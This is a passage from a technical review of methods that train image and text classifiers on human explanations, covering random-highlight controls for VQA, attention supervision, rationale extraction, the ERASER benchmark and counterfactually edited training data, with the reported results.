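The factor d(a) measures how far the wrong answer's meaning is from the correct one's, so "cattle" hardly counts as an error for "cow". If v* is region 2 and the wrong answer "hot dog" has a sensitivity of 0.9 to it, compared with 0.6 for the correct answer "banana", "hot dog" adds 0.3 × d("hot dog") to the loss.

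Wu and Mooney obtained the sets of regions in three ways, and one of them required no human explanations.

| Source of the regions | Accuracy on VQA-CP (%) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 39.7 |
| Nouns in the question and answer | 48.5 |
| Human attention maps | 49.2 |
| People's written explanations | 49.5 |

With the written explanations, the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to v* than the correct answer was on 19.6% of test questions, down from 35.5%. But human explanations accounted for at most one point of the ten-point gain in accuracy. The sets built from nouns contained just over half of the objects in the human sets, so they were far from random. The table alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the choice of regions mattered at all.

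### Random marks do as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the random-highlight control for both methods. They first repeated the training with human cues, which were attention maps for HINT and written explanations for self-critical reasoning. Then they inverted the cues by replacing each human score h with 1 − h, so that the least relevant regions became the most important. Finally, they gave every region a random score between 0 and 1, either once or again on each pass through the data. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over five runs.

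| Cues | HINT: test | HINT: training | Self-critical: test | Self-critical: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

Statistical tests found no significant difference in test accuracy between the versions of either method, with or without human cues, but all of them differed clearly from the baseline. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human cues and HINT with random cues were both right or both wrong on about 91% of test questions, compared with 84% for HINT with human cues and the baseline.

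Human cues made the explanations slightly more plausible but did not make the answers more accurate. With HINT, the rank correlation between sensitivities and human attention was 0.10 with human cues, about 0.05 with random ones and roughly zero with inverted ones. Shrestha and colleagues also counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant according to people. By this measure, only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of those from self-critical reasoning were properly grounded, and these were the highest figures for any version of each method.

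### Why fitting the training data less closely helps

All the versions in the table lost between 8 and 14 points of accuracy on the training data. Shrestha and colleagues think this drop caused the gain on the test, because the extra loss term acts as a regulariser and keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. This helps on VQA-CP because the answer frequencies differ between training and test. Among yes-or-no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test, so a model that has learned the preference for "no" less thoroughly gets more test questions right, whatever part of the image it uses.

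To test this account, they replaced the ranking loss with a penalty that has nothing to do with regions. It pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one:

loss = (error against the correct answer) + λ × (error against a score of zero for every answer)

This penalty gave a test accuracy of 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples. That is higher than HINT's accuracy and almost equal to that of self-critical reasoning.

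| Training | Yes or no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| Self-critical, human cues | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| Self-critical, fixed random cues | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Zero penalty | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Almost all of the improvement is on yes-or-no questions, as the regularisation account predicts. Counting questions, which require a model to locate objects, barely improved. The one sign that human cues may have helped is on the "other" questions, where self-critical reasoning did 2.9 points better with human cues than with random ones, though still only 0.8 points better than the baseline. The total hides this difference because self-critical reasoning did worse with human cues on yes-or-no questions.

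The zero penalty shows that generally weakening the fit is enough to produce the gain. This doesn't prove that HINT works the same way, but results on the original collection, where answer frequencies don't change, suggest that it does. When Shrestha and colleagues trained HINT on that collection using only the questions with human cues, as on VQA-CP, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on the same collection, but they used the whole training set.

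Teney, Kafle, Shrestha, Kanan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easily a method can exploit the VQA-CP benchmark. They wrote a program that looks only at a question's opening words and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, more than any published method they listed. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers had used the test set to choose their settings. This practice favours methods that happen to reverse the training frequencies.

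Teney and colleagues note that the gains could also come from the choice of questions, because those with human attention maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to the test set's. Further training on these questions could help even if the maps were useless. The random cues in the 2020 experiments would share this advantage, but the zero penalty did about as well on a random sample of questions, so the gains don't seem to depend on it.

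### Random controls on other tasks

Random highlights don't always work as well as human ones. They did worse in Yessenalina and colleagues' experiments on film reviews. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) reports gains in visual question answering that disappear when the highlights are random, as expected if the information in human highlights matters.

Results for language models fine-tuned on written explanations are mixed. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) replaced the explanations with several kinds of random text. Fine-tuning with most kinds still beat fine-tuning without explanations, and the paper suggests that the random words may act as regularising noise. But on several data sets, words drawn at random from a dictionary did no better than no explanations, so the content of the text made some difference.

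### The reply about missing visual information

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments gave human marks little chance to help. The models receive only an object detector's description of the image. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, training a model to rely on the cow's region teaches it nothing about cows. In GQA, a dataset whose questions come from detailed annotations of each image, the detector's output contained all the relevant visual information for only 30% of the training questions they used, 27% of the in-domain test questions and 26% of the out-of-domain ones.

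The marks were also inaccurate. Researchers usually mark any detected region that overlaps enough with the relevant object, regardless of what the detector found there. This marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of them matched the relevant objects in content as well as location.

Reich and Schultz corrected both problems in the training data. They described objects by name and attributes, inserted the relevant information the detector had missed, and marked only objects whose content matched. For the test, they did not change the detector's output, but they also reported accuracy on only the questions with complete information. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy on these questions, in per cent.

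| Method | Detector's output, marks by overlap | Repaired data, marks by overlap | Repaired data, marks by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Self-critical reasoning | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Attention supervision | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

With the detector's output, HINT did slightly worse than no feedback. With repaired data and accurate marks, it did 1.6 points better and self-critical reasoning did 1.8 points better. For both methods, the largest improvement came from repairing the data, which added 6.6 points even without feedback. Every method did better with more accurate marks, which is some evidence that the marks' content matters, though the difference was under one point for HINT and self-critical reasoning. With a larger model, HINT lowered accuracy by about two points even on repaired data,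 and self-critical reasoning made no difference.

This is a good reason not to conclude from the 2020 result that human marks can never help. But it doesn't restore the original explanation of the gains on VQA-CP, because random marks produced the same gains there under the same conditions. Reich and Schultz also ran no random-highlight control, so part of the improvement on repaired data could still come from regularisation. The benefits didn't carry over consistently when they tried the same repairs on questions with human attention maps, where the image annotations were much sparser. They acknowledge that their repairs depend on detailed annotations and an unusual way of describing images, which makes the repairs more useful for analysis than for building better systems.

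In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz agree that VQA-CP is a poor test of whether a model uses the right part of the image. A standard model without feedback answered 36% of the test questions correctly while relying on the wrong objects, and 14% while relying on the right ones. They built a new test from GQA in which the question stays the same but the relevant object changes, for example from a cat to a dog, and the correct answer changes with it. The same model scored 16% on this test after ordinary training and 64% after training on repaired data, with no ranking loss in either case.

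## Supervising attention and extracted evidence in text models

Supervising attention did not help Selvaraju and colleagues' image model on VQA-CP, but much of the recent work with highlighted text relies on it. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a network computes for each word in a text. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, gives each list a score, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

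weight of a word = exp(its score) / (sum over all words of exp(score))

It then multiplies each list by its weight, adds the results and classifies the text from the total. In the two-word positive review, if "excellent" has a score of 2 and "subtitled" a score of 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

In ordinary training, the weights become whatever helps to fit the labels. A highlight gives them a target of their own, which divides 1 equally among the marked words and gives the others 0. Training then minimises

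ordinary loss + λ × sum over words of (attention weight − target)²

If the annotator marked only "excellent", the penalty is 0.12² + 0.12², or about 0.03. Because the weights add to 1, raising the weights of marked words lowers the rest, including those of relevant words the annotator skipped. Other distance measures also work. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), for example, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Druck and colleagues did for labelled words.

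### Weighting sentences by their chance of being evidence

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) extended the use of highlights to neural text classifiers. Its convolutional network slides small filters over a sentence, and each filter responds to certain sequences of three to five words. The network keeps each filter's strongest response, and the resulting list of numbers represents the sentence.

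The network first learns to sort sentences into evidence for a positive label, evidence for a negative label, and neutral text. It then learns to classify whole documents from a weighted sum of their sentences, where a sentence's weight is the larger of its two evidence probabilities. A sentence with a 0.7 probability of being positive evidence and a 0.1 probability of being negative evidence gets a weight of 0.7.

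Zhang and colleagues tested this on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews and on reports of medical trials. For the trials, the network classified the risk of four kinds of bias, such as bias from patients knowing which treatment they received. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how often two experts agreed on a sample of the trials.

| Task | Equal weights | Attention without highlights | Weights from highlights | Experts |
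|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.1 | 86.7 | 90.4 | – |
| Random assignment | 72.6 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 85.0 |
| Concealed assignment | 72.9 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 74.2 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Blinding of those who assess outcomes | 63.6 | 63.3 | 69.7 | 83.2 |

The trial reports average about 300 sentences, and most have no highlight, so it is hard to learn from labels alone which sentence matters. But a support vector machine that also used the highlighted sentences came within 0.1 to 2.2 points of the network on these tasks. Much of the gain may therefore not depend on the neural design. On film reviews, contrast examples reached 88.9% in Zhang and colleagues' implementation, but Zaidan and colleagues reported 92.2% on a different test set, so it is unclear which method is better. All these figures are in-domain, and there was no control with random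 highlights.

### Translating highlights into attention

A highlight may be a poor target for attention. An annotator who marks "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean" as evidence about a hotel's cleanliness has marked "but" and "was" along with "clean". Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, trained a network to translate highlights into better targets:

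1. A classifier learns from tens of thousands of labelled beer reviews, which gives it useful attention weights.
2. A second network learns to predict those weights from the reviews and their highlights. A program generated these highlights, because collecting so many from people would have cost too much.
3. The second network converts human highlights on 200 hotel reviews into target weights.
4. A new classifier learns from the 200 labels and these targets.

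The team runs the first two steps jointly, with a term that makes the representations of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the translation also works on hotel reviews. For comparison, the team computed "oracle" targets by training a classifier on a large set of labelled hotel reviews and using its attention as the targets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Target for attention | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
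|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Highlights as marked | 82.1 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| Translated highlights | 84.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| Oracle | 85.4 | 92.1 | 92.4 |

Highlights used directly added 0.3 points on average, and translated ones added 3.5. A classifier trained without highlights needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled hotel reviews on the three tasks to match one trained with translated highlights. These figures overstate how many labels people's highlights can save by themselves, because the translation also depended on all the labelled beer reviews. The results also suggest that the attention most useful to a classifier differs from what people mark, so making attention look human and making a classifier accurate may be partly different goals.

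### Attention in transformers

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used far more annotations. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often take the shortcut of guessing from the hypothesis alone.

Their main model was BERT, a transformer whose layers each compute 12 sets of attention weights, called heads. The classifier takes its answer from a special marker at the start of the input, so they supervised that marker's attention in the last layer. In one example, the premise describes a wet brown dog swimming and the hypothesis describes a dog sleeping in his bed. An annotator explained that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. The program marks the content words that the sentences share with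 this explanation, which are "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog", and gives each a target attention weight of 0.25. It averages these targets with others based on words the annotators had highlighted directly.

The model trained on about 550,000 sentence pairs. The team shuffled the targets within each sentence as a random-highlight control. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the first two columns are averages over 25 runs.

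| Test data | No supervision | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source (SNLI) | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI pairs that defeat the hypothesis shortcut | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| Other kinds of text (MultiNLI) | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.4 |
| Pairs that defeat grammatical shortcuts (HANS) | 56.83 | 58.42 | – |
| Deliberately difficult pairs (ANLI) | 31.81 | 31.41 | – |

Shuffled targets made the model worse, so the gains here seem to come from what people marked, unlike HINT's gains on VQA-CP. The gains are small, though, and the in-domain gain shrank from 0.4 to 0.1 points with DeBERTa, a stronger model. Supervising the three most responsive heads worked better than supervising all 12, probably because different heads serve different functions. With all 12 supervised, the share of attention on the premise and the separator after it rose from 23% to 51%, which may explain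 why the model did better on pairs where the hypothesis shortcut fails.

Researchers now often use attention supervision to detect hate speech. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies the squared-error loss only to posts labelled offensive or hateful, and *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses marks on morally significant words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) also tries graded targets, which can represent that only some annotators marked a word. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) report in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that results vary by task and model.

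### Classifying and tagging with one network

Another design leaves attention alone and gives the network a second task. The same layers read the text and feed two outputs, one that predicts the label and one that predicts, for each word, whether a person would mark it. Training minimises

label loss + λ × sum over words of −log(probability of the correct tag)

where the correct tag is "marked" or "unmarked". The highlights can affect the label only through the shared layers, in the hope that features that are useful for finding evidence are also useful for classification.

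The label output doesn't have to use the features that the tagging output uses. Suppose the shared layers compute one number that detects "excellent" and another that detects "subtitled". The tagging output can use the first and the label output the second, so the network tags every review perfectly but still classifies by the kind of film. Kamp and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which attention supervision worked better than joint tagging. They suggest that either the tagger learned too little or the classifier made too little use of what the tagger learned.

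Attention supervision ties the marks more closely to the label, but it doesn't exclude the other words either. By the last layer of a transformer, the vector at the position of "excellent" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a network can put all its attention there and still use "subtitled". Zhang and colleagues' network mixes less information between words because it reads each sentence separately, but it still gives neutral sentences some weight and takes in the whole of an important sentence, including any shortcut in it.

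### Showing the classifier only the evidence

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the model in two. An extractor reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and a predictor sees only those words. Their method needs no highlights. For a text with a numerical rating, training minimises the average of

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected)

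The second term keeps the selection short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words.

They trained the model to predict ratings of a beer's look, smell and palate, then checked whether the words it selected came from sentences about the right aspect. For look, 96% did, compared with 81% of the words with the highest attention weights in an ordinary attention model. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%. However, reviewers who like a beer's look tend to like its smell too, so a model can predict one rating from words about the other. The team had selected reviews in which these ratings were less correlated, which gave the extractor less reason to do this.

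With highlights, training can replace the penalties on the selection with a comparison to the human marks. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give both versions compactly:

without marks: label loss + λ × (words selected)

with marks: label loss + (λ / L) × sum over words of cross-entropy(human mark, selection)

Here L is the number of words in the text, and the cross-entropy is the same kind of loss used for tagging. The formula treats all marks alike, although Carton and colleagues found that some highlights are much more useful to a predictor than others.

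### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Gradient training needs to know how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. A slight change in the extractor usually leaves its selection exactly the same, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. Lei and colleagues therefore have the extractor output a probability for each word and draw the selection at random. The expected loss changes smoothly with these probabilities, and its gradient is the average, over random selections, of

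loss × gradient of log(probability of that selection)

Suppose the extractor selects "excellent" with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The slope of the expected loss with respect to that probability is −0.8. A draw that includes the word gives a slope estimate of 0.2 × 1/0.5, or 0.4, and a draw that leaves it out gives 1 × (−1/0.5), or −2. These average to the correct slope, but each estimate is far off, and this noise can make training unstable.

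Newer models, including those in *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), mostly use the Gumbel-softmax instead. It adds random noise to the extractor's scores and converts them to numbers between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or 1, so ordinary gradients can pass through. Carton and colleagues use these numbers to blend each word's representation with a placeholder's. For a word with a value of 0.9, the blend is nine-tenths the word's representation and one-tenth the placeholder's.

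### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven data sets with human highlights so that researchers could compare such models. The benchmark measures plausibility by the overlap between a model's highlights and human ones. For faithfulness, it uses two differences in the model's confidence in its answer:

comprehensiveness = confidence on full text − confidence without the highlight

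sufficiency = confidence on full text − confidence on the highlight alone

Comprehensiveness tests a model's own highlights by deleting them from the text, the same deletion used to make contrast examples, and measuring how far the model's confidence drops. Sufficiency measures the drop when the model sees only the highlights. If confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the highlights and 0.85 on the highlights alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. Faithful highlights should have a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero.

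DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model with and without human marks. The label scores below are accuracy for the common-sense questions and F-scores for the other tasks. Overlap is an F-score computed over words.

| Task | Label score, no marks | Label score, marks | Overlap, no marks | Overlap, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| Fact checking | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.234 |
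| Reading comprehension | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.456 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.000 | 0.331 |
| Natural language inference | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.379 | 0.692 |

The marks often made the explanations much more plausible but hardly changed the label scores. Without marks, training the extractor failed on reading comprehension and common-sense questions, but the labels were almost as accurate. On the other two tasks, which use very long documents, the extracted evidence did not overlap with the marks at all, whether or not the extractor was trained on them.

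DeYoung and colleagues measured only plausibility for these models, because they regard extraction as faithful by construction. If the selection stays the same, changing an unselected word cannot change the label, a guarantee that attention and tagging lack. But the extractor reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the label by changing the selection.

### Passing the label through the selection

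*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) shows how training an extractor and a predictor together can make the explanation worthless. Suppose the extractor works out the label from the full text, then selects the first token of every negative text and the last token of every positive one. The predictor only has to learn which position goes with which label. The selection is as short as possible and is enough for a perfect prediction, but it doesn't show what the label was based on. For example, the extractor could classify a film review as positive because it contains the word "subtitled", but select only the final full stop.

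Something like this happened with Lei and colleagues' model on beer reviews. It tended to select colour words, which appear in most descriptions of a beer's look. The paper interprets this as a code in which some colours stand for good ratings and others for bad ones. The code generalised poorly, with an accuracy of 76.4% compared with 82.3% for a classifier that saw the full text.

To fix this, the paper adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training penalizes the extractor unless this network does clearly worse than the predictor, so the extractor has to select the real evidence. The table shows the effect on reviews of a beer's look, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. In the last two rows, the extractor also received a predicted label as input, which makes a code easy to learn.

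| Extractor | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with the third network | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Extractor given a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with the third network | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The third network helped most where the problem was worst, but even then the unselected words revealed the label in nearly three-quarters of reviews.

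Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, attribute the problem to training the extractor and predictor together. Their check, EVAL-X, scores the selections with a separate predictor trained to estimate the label from any subset of the input. Because this predictor isn't trained with the extractor, the two can't develop a shared code, so a lone full stop does little to help it predict the label.

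*Hide&Seek* (2026) points out that a selection can also show real evidence while hiding part of the reasoning. Suppose the right diagnosis depends on blood pressure in patients over 60 and on weight in everyone else. If the extractor selects blood pressure for the older patients and weight for the others, the predictor can infer the age group from which measurement it receives. Age then affects every diagnosis but never appears in an explanation, and the length penalty favors leaving it out.

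The location of human highlights can also reveal the label. In the natural language inference data, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction, but could highlight only the hypothesis if the premise neither implied nor contradicted it. When Carton and colleagues included texts reduced to their human highlights in training, the model classified such texts with nearly 100% accuracy, which they think is probably due to this leak.

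### Whether people find the explanations better

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked online workers to compare explanations from Zhang and colleagues' network with those from the version that learns attention without human highlights. For each of 166 film reviews that both models had classified correctly, workers saw two copies, each with one model's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or called the two equal. At least two workers who had passed a test question had to agree.

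Workers preferred the sentences picked by the network trained on highlights for 43% of reviews and those picked by the network trained without highlights for 20%, and rated them equal for 36%. The sentences picked by attention without highlights still beat three random sentences by 57% to 16%. In the examples Strout and colleagues give, the network trained without highlights tended to pick plot summary, while the one trained on highlights picked sentences of opinion.

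The workers judged how well the sentences supported a label, so the study measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks had misclassified. The network trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other network more often picked sentences that supported the correct one. In these reviews, a person checking the answers would have had a better chance of noticing the other network's mistakes, but there were too few reviews to draw a firm conclusion.

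## Training on inputs whose marked or unmarked parts are changed

Developers who supervise attention or penalise gradients correct an explanation of the model and rely on its behaviour changing to match. They can also train the behaviour directly by changing part of an input and specifying what the model should then answer. Contrast examples are a limited form of this, in which developers delete the evidence and require only a lower score from the model.

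### Edits that reverse the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Counterfactually augmented data combine the original reviews with the rewritten copies.

In the two-review example, an editor would change "excellent, subtitled" to "dreadful, subtitled" and "dreadful, sequel" to "excellent, sequel". "Subtitled" and "sequel" would then each occur once under each label, and the smallest weights that fit all four reviews would be those of the sentiment rule. Training needs no mask, attribution or extra loss, because each edited copy has its own label.

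Editing also lets people express things they can't express by highlighting. Some workers swapped adjectives or raised a rating from 3 to 8 out of 10. Others put "thriller-drama" in sarcastic quotation marks, or wrote that a setting was "supposed to be" fantastic. A revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. However, there is usually more than one way to make a minimal edit. When two people edited the same review, both changed only 26% of the positions that either of them changed, on average, and 16% in the longest reviews.

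The table gives accuracy in per cent on original and rewritten test reviews.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine: original | Support vector machine: rewritten | BERT: original | BERT: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

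The support vector machine trained on original reviews does little better than guessing on rewritten ones. It has a large negative weight for "horror" and a large positive weight for "romantic". A rewritten horror review is still about a horror film, so these words no longer predict the label when original and rewritten reviews are mixed. A model trained on the mixture scores one or two points lower on original reviews than one trained on the same number of originals, as one would expect if the shortcuts had been helping there.

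Reviews from other sites are a better test of the method than rewritten reviews. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, which somewhat inflates the scores on rewritten reviews. BERT could tell a rewritten review from an original 77% of the time.

### Corrupting the evidence, or everything else

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small causal model to suggest why the edits might help. One feature, x₁, determines the outcome, as sentiment determines a review's label. Another, x₂, is only correlated with x₁ through a common cause, as genre might be. Linear regression gives x₂ a weight of zero if it observes x₁ exactly. If x₁ has measurement noise with variance s, however, x₂ becomes useful for guessing its true value. With every other variance and coefficient set to 1, the weights are

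weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)

weight of x₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

The weights of x₁ and x₂ are 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1, and they are equal at s = 3. Noise on x₂ has the opposite effect. At s = 1, adding noise with variance 5 to x₂ lowers its weight to 0.05 and raises that of x₁ to 0.65. Words in a review aren't noisy measurements, but Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of them has a similar effect.

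If this account is right, replacing evidence words in the training data with random words should make a classifier depend more on shortcuts, so its accuracy should fall most out of domain. Replacing the other words should lower out-of-domain accuracy less, or even raise it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the team replaced all the words of one kind. The out-of-domain test used Yelp reviews.

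| Classifier and source of the marks | Evidence replaced: in-domain | Evidence replaced: Yelp | Rest replaced: in-domain | Rest replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, workers' edits | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, workers' edits | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Support vector machine, 2007 highlights | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, 2007 highlights | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

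Corrupting the words people had marked as evidence always hurt accuracy more on Yelp than in domain. Corrupting the unmarked words always hurt less on Yelp, though accuracy there rose in only two of the four cases. The pattern did not appear when Kaushik and colleagues chose the words by attention weights or gradients instead of human marks. This suggests a way to test any set of highlights without judging whether they look right, although they call their analysis speculative.

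They also tried replacing the human editors with four programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, with the best program chosen separately for each site.

| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Originals and the best program's rewrites | 78.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
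| Originals and human rewrites | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

### The limits of minimal edits

Edits have been less successful in natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited sentence pairs improved out-of-domain accuracy, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edits could also make models less robust on examples designed to be difficult. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

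*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) traces the mixed results to the kinds of edit people make. If editors reverse labels by adding "not" and never change numbers, a model trained on their edits may fail when "two" becomes "three", even if a model trained on ordinary data would have learned to use the number. Words that editors leave unchanged appear under both labels, so the model learns to treat them as irrelevant. Highlighting carries the same risk for unmarked words. The benefit of edited data also levels off as the data grow, which suggests that further edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change.

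Variety may therefore matter more than keeping the edits small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to reverse the sentiment of reviews with larger, more natural changes. Training on the edited reviews improved accuracy in and out of domain, and in some settings it worked better than training on the human edits.

### The worst change to the irrelevant features

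A developer can also do the reverse and change the irrelevant part of an input while keeping its label. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, took masks that mark irrelevant pixels and trained networks to minimise

loss on the input + α × (largest loss after any allowed change)

An allowed change alters each masked pixel by at most κ and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The weight of the second term is α.

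In a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to find. If "subtitled" has weight u, changing its value by up to κ can lower the positive review's score by as much as κ × |u|. Suppose training is set up to find the smallest weights that keep the score at least 1 even after this change. By symmetry, "dreadful" and "sequel" get the same weights with the signs reversed.

| κ | excellent | subtitled | Score of an "excellent sequel" |
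|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At κ = 1 the allowed changes include deleting the word altogether, and training returns the sentiment rule.

In a neural network no formula gives the worst change, so Heo and colleagues approximate it in three ways:

- **Random noise:** Training averages the loss over several copies of the input with noise on the masked pixels.
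- **Adversarial search:** A search takes seven small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. It may miss the worst change.
- **Interval bounds:** Training starts with the range of values each masked pixel can take and calculates the range of every later value, layer by layer. No allowed change can produce a loss above the resulting limit. But the method works badly in large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for those with fewer than four layers.

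### What a zero gradient leaves open

A gradient penalty controls the slope at the training inputs, while this loss covers a region around each of them. Heo and colleagues analyse the difference for Gaussian process regression, which predicts by averaging over many possible functions, weighted by how well they fit the data. In their analysis, each input has two features, the second of which is irrelevant. The expected roughness of the functions, r, is large if they can change over short distances and small if they are very smooth.

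Their first theorem assumes that the gradient penalty has made the output's slope along the irrelevant feature exactly zero at every training point. Changing that feature by δ can still change the output by at least an amount proportional to r × δ. The only remedy is to make r small. In a network, developers usually cannot set the smoothness of each feature separately, so making r small would also limit how sharply the output can respond to relevant features.

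For training against changes, the second theorem gives an upper limit on how far the output can move:

2 × C × r × d × f

Here d is the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, between a possible input and its nearest training point, and f is the largest output. C is the largest distance, along the same feature, from any input to one on which training achieved a low loss. Better training against changes can shrink C, and therefore the whole limit, towards zero without making the function smoother.

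The proof of the first theorem uses an approximation that holds only for small changes, and Gaussian processes aren't neural networks. Heo and colleagues also fitted a small network to points in a plane, where only the horizontal position mattered. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical beside every training point but curved between them. It became straight only when they added a strong penalty on the weights. With interval bounds, the boundary was nearly straight without the weight penalty.

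### Too many irrelevant features

Training against changes has its own weakness, which shows up when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer in the training data, while the one relevant feature equals it with an error of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues prove that if training adds random noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant features, linear regression gives

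weight of the relevant feature = K / (D + K)

weight of each irrelevant feature = 1 / (D + K)

With K = 10, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with ten and 0.1 with ninety. The noise is independent across features, so it averages out when the model spreads its weight over many of them.

This result applies only to random noise. In a linear model, the exact worst change lowers the score by κ times the sum of the absolute weights, and spreading the weight over more features doesn't reduce that sum. Heo and colleagues expect problems with the other approximations too, because the worst change is harder to find when half the pixels in an image can vary.

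### Digits, leaves and skin lesions

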